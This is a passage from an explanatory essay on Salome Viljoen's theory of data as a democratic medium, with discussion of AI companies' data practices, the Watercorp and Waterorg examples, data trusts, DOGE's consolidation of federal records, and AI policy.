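Goldenfein and colleagues argue that mechanism design on platforms has become a tool for "information domination", in which the designer controls the other participants and shifts social costs in its own favour. They think this weakens economists' original reasons for using mechanism design. The auction supports the argument about platforms, but the mathematics is not at fault. Economists have used similar methods to assign pupils to schools and match kidney donors with patients, where the designer does not profit from a worse deal for the participants.

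### The overselling objection

Companies may not predict people as well as they claim. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the term "AI snake oil" for products that promise more than they can deliver. In his 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis*, Tim Hwang compares behavioural advertising to the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008, because buyers in both markets paid for value that may not have existed. If these critics are right, a theory built on prediction value might support the industry's exaggerated claims.

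Parsons and Viljoen reply that overselling is a reason to distinguish exchange value from prediction value. Suppose advertisers pay $3 for a targeted advertisement and $1 for an untargeted one, but both produce equal sales. The targeting then has an exchange value of $2 and no prediction value for the advertiser. A regulator who looked only at the price would not see that the targeting failed to increase sales.

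This is a good answer, but it needs a measurement that Parsons and Viljoen do not supply. They argue that data must be valuable to companies in some way because companies spend so much on it. Investors also spent heavily on bad mortgages before 2008, so spending alone proves little. Parsons and Viljoen accept that some of the spending on data is speculation, and they call for more empirical research.

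Even a useless prediction can do harm. If the hiring software is wrong about Becca, she still loses the job.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the importance of computing power

Parsons and Viljoen wrote mainly about platforms. They describe training AI models as one way to distil prediction value into a product, and they say that data may not be the largest source of value in the digital economy. Applying the three scripts to OpenAI and Anthropic extends Viljoen's theory, and the scripts fit them only in part.

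Both companies earn most of their money by selling access to their models through subscriptions and usage fees. Their business differs from Meta's because a customer who pays for working computer code is not paying to learn what other people will do.

Their use of customers' conversations fits the theory better. In early 2026 OpenAI trained its models on consumer chats unless the user opted out, and excluded business customers' data by default. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to allow training on the chats of users who did not opt out, and to keep those chats for up to five years. The change did not affect its commercial customers. Using conversations to improve a product is indirect conversion, although the improvement may come more from better reasoning than from knowledge about people.

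Advertising makes OpenAI's business more like Pineapple's. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would use their conversations to choose which advertisements to display, but would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. Pineapple could make the same promise, because it too profits from its data without selling anyone's records. The following month, Anthropic said that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of advertising.

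The data used to build the models is harder to classify. By early 2024 Reddit had agreed licences for its data worth $203 million and had paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. This looks like direct conversion, since Reddit sold a record of human activity. But Parsons and Viljoen hold that whether data is social depends partly on how it is used. An advertiser might study a Reddit thread to predict what its readers will buy, while an AI company might use it to teach a model how to explain a recipe. Only the advertiser is clearly seeking prediction value as Parsons and Viljoen define it.

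Computing power and models probably now matter more than data about people for what OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell. Models can improve at mathematics and programming by practising on problems with answers a computer can check, which takes many chips but little data about people. Parsons and Viljoen's shorter piece lists the chipmaker Nvidia among companies known for extensive commercial surveillance, and counts it as one of nine companies with data-intensive practices among the twelve largest in 2023. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so its size is poor evidence for the value of data about people.

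Data about people still matters most where a company earns money by influencing them, as Meta does. It could become more important to chatbot companies if they start to rely on advertising, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships in their own words. Pineapple's clients had to infer Becca's pregnancy from her habits, but she might tell a chatbot about it directly.

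## Democratic control of data and the state's use of it

Neither Ben nor Becca can escape a company's inferences by managing their own data carefully. Viljoen instead proposes treating data as a "democratic medium", a collective resource governed by institutions that represent everyone affected, including people who supplied no data. She explains this in the last part of her 2021 article, using two invented organisations that collect the same data.

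### Watercorp and Waterorg

Watercorp is a company that records every time a household runs a tap, fills a kettle or waters a herb garden. It could use these records to help people save water. It could also charge more at busy times, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a drought-prone town, collects the same records to reduce consumption and plan how to share out water as it becomes scarcer. The poorest districts, where more minority residents live, face the greatest risk of shortages.

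Cate, one of the residents who object to Waterorg's scheme, fears that the authority will use the data against her. Viljoen argues that a right to refuse would not address this fear, because Waterorg can learn about households like Cate's from her neighbours' data. But if many people refuse, the authority may plan badly for everyone.

Some invented numbers illustrate both points. Suppose 900 households use 400 litres a day each and 100 use 1,000 litres, for a total of 460,000 litres a day. If Cate, a heavy user, withdraws and Waterorg estimates the total from the other 999 households, it gets about 459,500. If half the heavy users withdraw, the estimate falls to about 431,600 and is 6% too low.

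Viljoen makes a similar point about COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, which health authorities wanted 60% of the population to use. She also cites evidence that the apps helped with far fewer users, so voluntary collection can fall short of its target and still be useful. Waterorg might also manage with much less detail. It could measure the town's total consumption at the pumping station, and monthly meter readings might be enough for most planning. The example shows why a town may need data from nearly everyone, but not why the data must be detailed enough to reveal when people brush their teeth.

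### When collection may be compulsory

Viljoen holds that Waterorg's data collection may be legitimate even if nobody can opt out, provided that the people affected have "full institutional recognition". This means they have standing to shape what the data is for and how the authority collects it. Waterorg's residents can help set its goals through democratic politics, while Watercorp's households can at most leave or ask for payment. The constitution also limits what Waterorg may do to each resident.

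This condition rests on relational equality, the view that equality depends on how people relate to one another as well as how much each has. Viljoen takes it mainly from the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote that equality requires people to relate to each other as equals, and Iris Marion Young, who called thorough democracy the opposite of domination. Suppose Watercorp paid every household an equal share of its profits. It could still double the price of water at breakfast time without asking anyone, so for Viljoen the households would not have an equal say.

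The same view explains why Cate has no veto. Viljoen wants an institution that has to consider both Cate's interest in privacy and a poorer household's interest in having water.

She offered a related argument in January 2021 in *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions of freedom*, an interview with the writer Yancey Strickler. She said that if people owe one another a fair response to climate change, perhaps they also owe one another their water data. Strickler said her idea of shared data had reminded a chief executive of Cambridge Analytica. Viljoen replied that the wrong there was drafting people into a project they profoundly disagree with. But Waterorg also drafts Cate into such a project. Viljoen can distinguish the two cases only by the project's purpose and Cate's say in it, so her defence of compulsory collection depends on Cate having a real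 say.

Public ownership does not guarantee democratic control of data. Viljoen's list of Watercorp's possible abuses includes experiments to find out what makes people pay their bills, and she cites a real trial in Nairobi that tested whether cutting off tenants' water made landlords pay. The county government owns the water company involved in that trial.

Viljoen would still let individuals object to being singled out or re-identified from data meant to show general trends, and would give them rights over biometric identifiers that verify who they are. She also accepts that people have an interest in their dignity, but thinks the law often has to protect it for a whole category of data. One user of a fertility app may want to keep an early pregnancy private, while another wants to share the same information to get the app's help. A ban on collecting it would protect the first user and frustrate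 the second, so someone has to weigh their interests against each other.

### Statistical agencies, trusts and worker collectives

Viljoen suggests expanding some existing institutions into more general bodies for governing data. The US Census Bureau, other statistical agencies and public libraries have long handled information under strict limits on what it can be used for and strong confidentiality rules. A law could also require companies to give national statistical offices access to private datasets.

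Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed a system modelled on drug patents. A company would have exclusive use of its data for a set number of years, after which the data would pass to a public trust or an independent agency. Viljoen (2022) gives a rationale for such measures in *An Argument For Positive Political Theories of Data Governance*. She argues that the law should let people make positive demands on privately held data, as well as protect them from data collection. She also argues that it should treat control of data as a form of power and decide who may exercise it.

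Other models are local or belong to workers. Barcelona set up a civic data trust to manage data about the city as a commons. Labour activists have begun building worker data collectives, which record wage theft and safety violations so that workers can bargain over the software that manages them. In South Africa, fishing communities use the Abalobi platform to track where their catch is sold, and fishing cooperatives decide together how to run it.

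Viljoen is more sceptical of private data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people who supplied it. Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, defended a version at an Australian seminar, published as ADM+S's *Rethinking Data in the Platform World* (2021). Under her proposal, users would share the income from their combined data, and a trustee would negotiate with companies for them. The seminar's host, Jake Goldenfein, worried that this would encourage people to exploit their own data as fully as possible. Pistor agreed that this was a danger and suggested that the trust's founding contract could rule out some uses.

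Viljoen objects that such a trust pools the rights of data subjects and so still excludes people like Ben. If everyone who uploaded a tattoo picture joined, the trustee would owe duties to Adam but not to Ben, whom the police detain. A municipal trust could do better because it would answer to residents whether or not they had supplied data, but it would help Ben only if he lived in that municipality.

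European law has since allowed people to act together on their data, but each person keeps the underlying rights, a limit Viljoen foresaw. She noted in 2021 that many commentators thought the EU's proposed Data Governance Act would conflict with individual rights, because people would hand over rights they cannot legally give away. The act became law in 2022 and has applied since September 2023. It regulates data cooperatives and other intermediaries, but it gives data-protection law priority in any conflict, and its preamble states that people cannot waive their rights under the GDPR.

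### Objections to democratic control

Cate could answer that a town is more dangerous than a company because it has police and courts. Viljoen accepts that public data collection always carries a risk of oppression, but she argues that no welfare state can work without collecting personal information, and that companies can also coerce people when no public body oversees them. In a footnote she adds that most of the well-known American scandals over police technology involved private firms selling surveillance products.

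Many people do not trust the state with their data, whatever its legal form. Strickler asked Viljoen how to rebuild that trust, and she said the debate should be more specific about which data is worth collecting, such as water use rather than shoe preferences. This is useful advice, but it gives a distrustful person little reason to share their water data. In a Mozilla survey that she cites, almost all the organisations building alternative data institutions thought users would trust a collective of their peers more than the government. This is a problem for her theory, because collectives of peers are also the bodies most likely to overlook outsiders.

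A majority may also vote to use data against a minority. That would fail Viljoen's standard, since she judges data partly by whether it creates relations of domination. She does not say who would enforce that standard against an elected body. Constitutional limits, which Waterorg has, are the obvious answer, but they work only if courts will enforce them.

Viljoen's article also leaves open which public should decide, listing this among the questions her theory raises. At the seminar she suggested matching the institution to the data, with municipal trusts for local movement and ecological data, unions for workplace data, and a coalition of statistical offices and science foundations for data that companies have already gathered. Immigration data fits none of these well. The undocumented immigrants whom agencies traced with Venntel's data could not vote for the government that bought it.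 An institution that represented everyone affected would have to include people whom the state does not recognise as members, and Viljoen offers no design for such an institution.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, asked at the seminar whether data was the right target. If an employer dismisses someone for being pregnant, she suggested, the wrong is the dismissal. Viljoen compared data to a stem cell, because a company can use the same data to build whatever kind of business best avoids regulation. This is a good reason to govern data as well as its uses. But the ordinary law against dismissing pregnant workers is still necessary, and it would protect Becca even before any new institutions were set up.

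Christine Parker, of Melbourne Law School, asked Viljoen whether better data would reduce consumption, or whether Parker would just buy more shoes that were each slightly more sustainable. Viljoen conceded that computing uses so many resources that some otherwise valuable projects might do the climate more harm than good.

### Federal data under Trump

Since 2025 the US government has been a harder test than Waterorg. That January, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), at first under Elon Musk, with the stated aim of cutting waste. On 20 March he ordered agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records, as Makena Kelly and Vittoria Elliott reported in a *Wired* article excerpted in FlowingData's *Ignoring citizens privacy to build a centralized database and track people* (2025). The administration presented the order as a way to stop fraud and duplication,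 and officials also said that using AI at scale required combining the data.

In *The Right Understands That All Governance Is Data Governance*, published that May, Viljoen argued that DOGE was building the central information system for a government run with AI and few workers, and that saving money was never its real purpose. Whoever controlled the system could stop payments, track union opposition or find immigrants. She thought the main check on mass deportation had been the difficulty of locating people rather than the law, since the courts defer to the president on immigration. She pointed to reports that Palantir was building a database to find immigrants and that the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), would share records with immigration enforcement. The administration could also cut immigrants off from banks and benefits by adding their names to the Social Security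 Administration's list of the dead.

Meanwhile, the government was collecting less data of other kinds. Viljoen listed cuts to data on the climate, drug use, mental health and maternal deaths, and argued that these cuts removed evidence people could use to hold the government to account. *Data as Policy* (Price and Freilich, 2025) describes how a government can supply data to encourage innovation, or suppress it to weaken regulation without changing the law.

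Viljoen's account of officials' motives is more speculative than her account of the data. Officials could want both savings and control, and some of the systems she described were still plans. Still, the consolidation has alarmed people who favour linking public records. The Data Quality Campaign, which has spent 20 years helping states link data safely, objected to DOGE's seemingly unlimited access to federal databases. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that agencies had deliberately kept many records apart, partly to stop one branch of government from using them to punish people.

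When Viljoen wrote, a court order restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction in June 2025 while the case continued. In November the government's personnel chief said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, but the dispute over data continued. *Data Matters* (2025), the Open Technology Institute's review of the administration's first year, describes how the institute helped a state agency respond to federal demands for wider access to residents' data. It also reports that several states had delayed, defunded or dissolved the committees that review maternal deaths. The institute campaigns on these issues, and its claim that DOGE put millions of Americans at risk is about exposure and does not count people harmed. In February 2026 the office of Representative Lori Trahan published a report on modernising the Privacy Act, the 1974 law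 that restricts how agencies share personal records.

### Does this count against public data?

Viljoen's footnote about police technology now looks too reassuring. Palantir is a private contractor, but the tax and Social Security records came from the government's own files. People had supplied that information because the law required it or because they needed a benefit. In 2021, Viljoen cited the IRS as an example of data collection that no government could do without. Another of her examples was the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trump dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

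A defender of Viljoen's theory can answer that DOGE did not meet her condition of democratic control. Immigrants who filed tax returns had no say in whether immigration officers could see those returns, and the administration tried to bypass the rules that protected them. Viljoen argues that breaking such rules also damages government, because people who fear deportation will stop giving information to the tax authority.

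This answer is sound but incomplete. An elected president ordered the consolidation, so DOGE would have met the condition if winning an election were enough. The condition has to include limits that a new government cannot easily remove, such as separate databases, narrow purposes and independent courts. Viljoen mentions purpose limits and confidentiality in 2021, but she says little about how they would survive a hostile government.

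The problem gets worse over time because citizens who give data to the state cannot foresee its later uses. Viljoen had objected to paying people for data because sellers cannot foresee them either. Immigration officers could use Waterorg's records to estimate how many people live at an address, even if the town had collected the records to prepare for drought and every resident had approved. Deleting old records would offer some protection against such uses that voting could not.

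The Privacy Act also complicates her case against individual rights. She says the act forbids agencies to share a person's records with one another without that person's written consent. It has many exceptions, but it was one of the main legal obstacles to DOGE. A default ban on sharing protects everyone at once, even though the law frames it in terms of individual consent. Such a rule may be more useful against the state than her 2021 article suggests.

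Stopping the collection of public data is also risky. The administration's cuts to health and climate data made it harder for people to judge what it was doing. At the end of her essay, Viljoen calls defence in the courts "absolutely the correct posture" for now, but urges the left to decide what public data systems it wants to build afterwards.

### What she asks of AI policy

Viljoen's position on AI follows from her interest in what the public can build. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It also required developers of powerful general-purpose models to notify the government when training them and to share safety test results, according to BigDATAwire's *Biden's Executive Order on AI and Data Privacy Gets Mostly Favorable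 Reactions* (2023).

When the Law and Political Economy Project collected scholars' responses to President Biden's executive order on AI, Viljoen chose to write about its support for AI research outside industry (Berkman Klein Center, *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Under the order, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power, data and models. A safety test can show whether a company's model is dangerous, but the company still decides what to build. Public research capacity could let other people make some of those decisions. Her 2025 essay applies the same concern to government. She mocks DOGE's "bad AI" for apparently deleting a web page about the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the first atomic bomb, while removing references to LGBT history from websites. But she warns that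 an integrated data system would be powerful even if the AI were poor.

Safety and fairness rules still address harms that public ownership would not prevent. A model that helps someone attack a water supply is dangerous whether a company or a university built it, and a publicly owned hiring system could discriminate against Becca as easily as a private one. Regulators can also begin testing for such failures before anyone settles who should control the technology. Biden's order also went beyond safety. Just Security's *Experts React* (2023) lists labour, consumer protection and innovation among the order's eight priorities, although the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, writing alongside Viljoen, found its safeguards for workers inadequate.

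The duty to report safety tests also served a purpose close to Viljoen's own, because it gave a public body a right to information that companies would otherwise have kept private. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.
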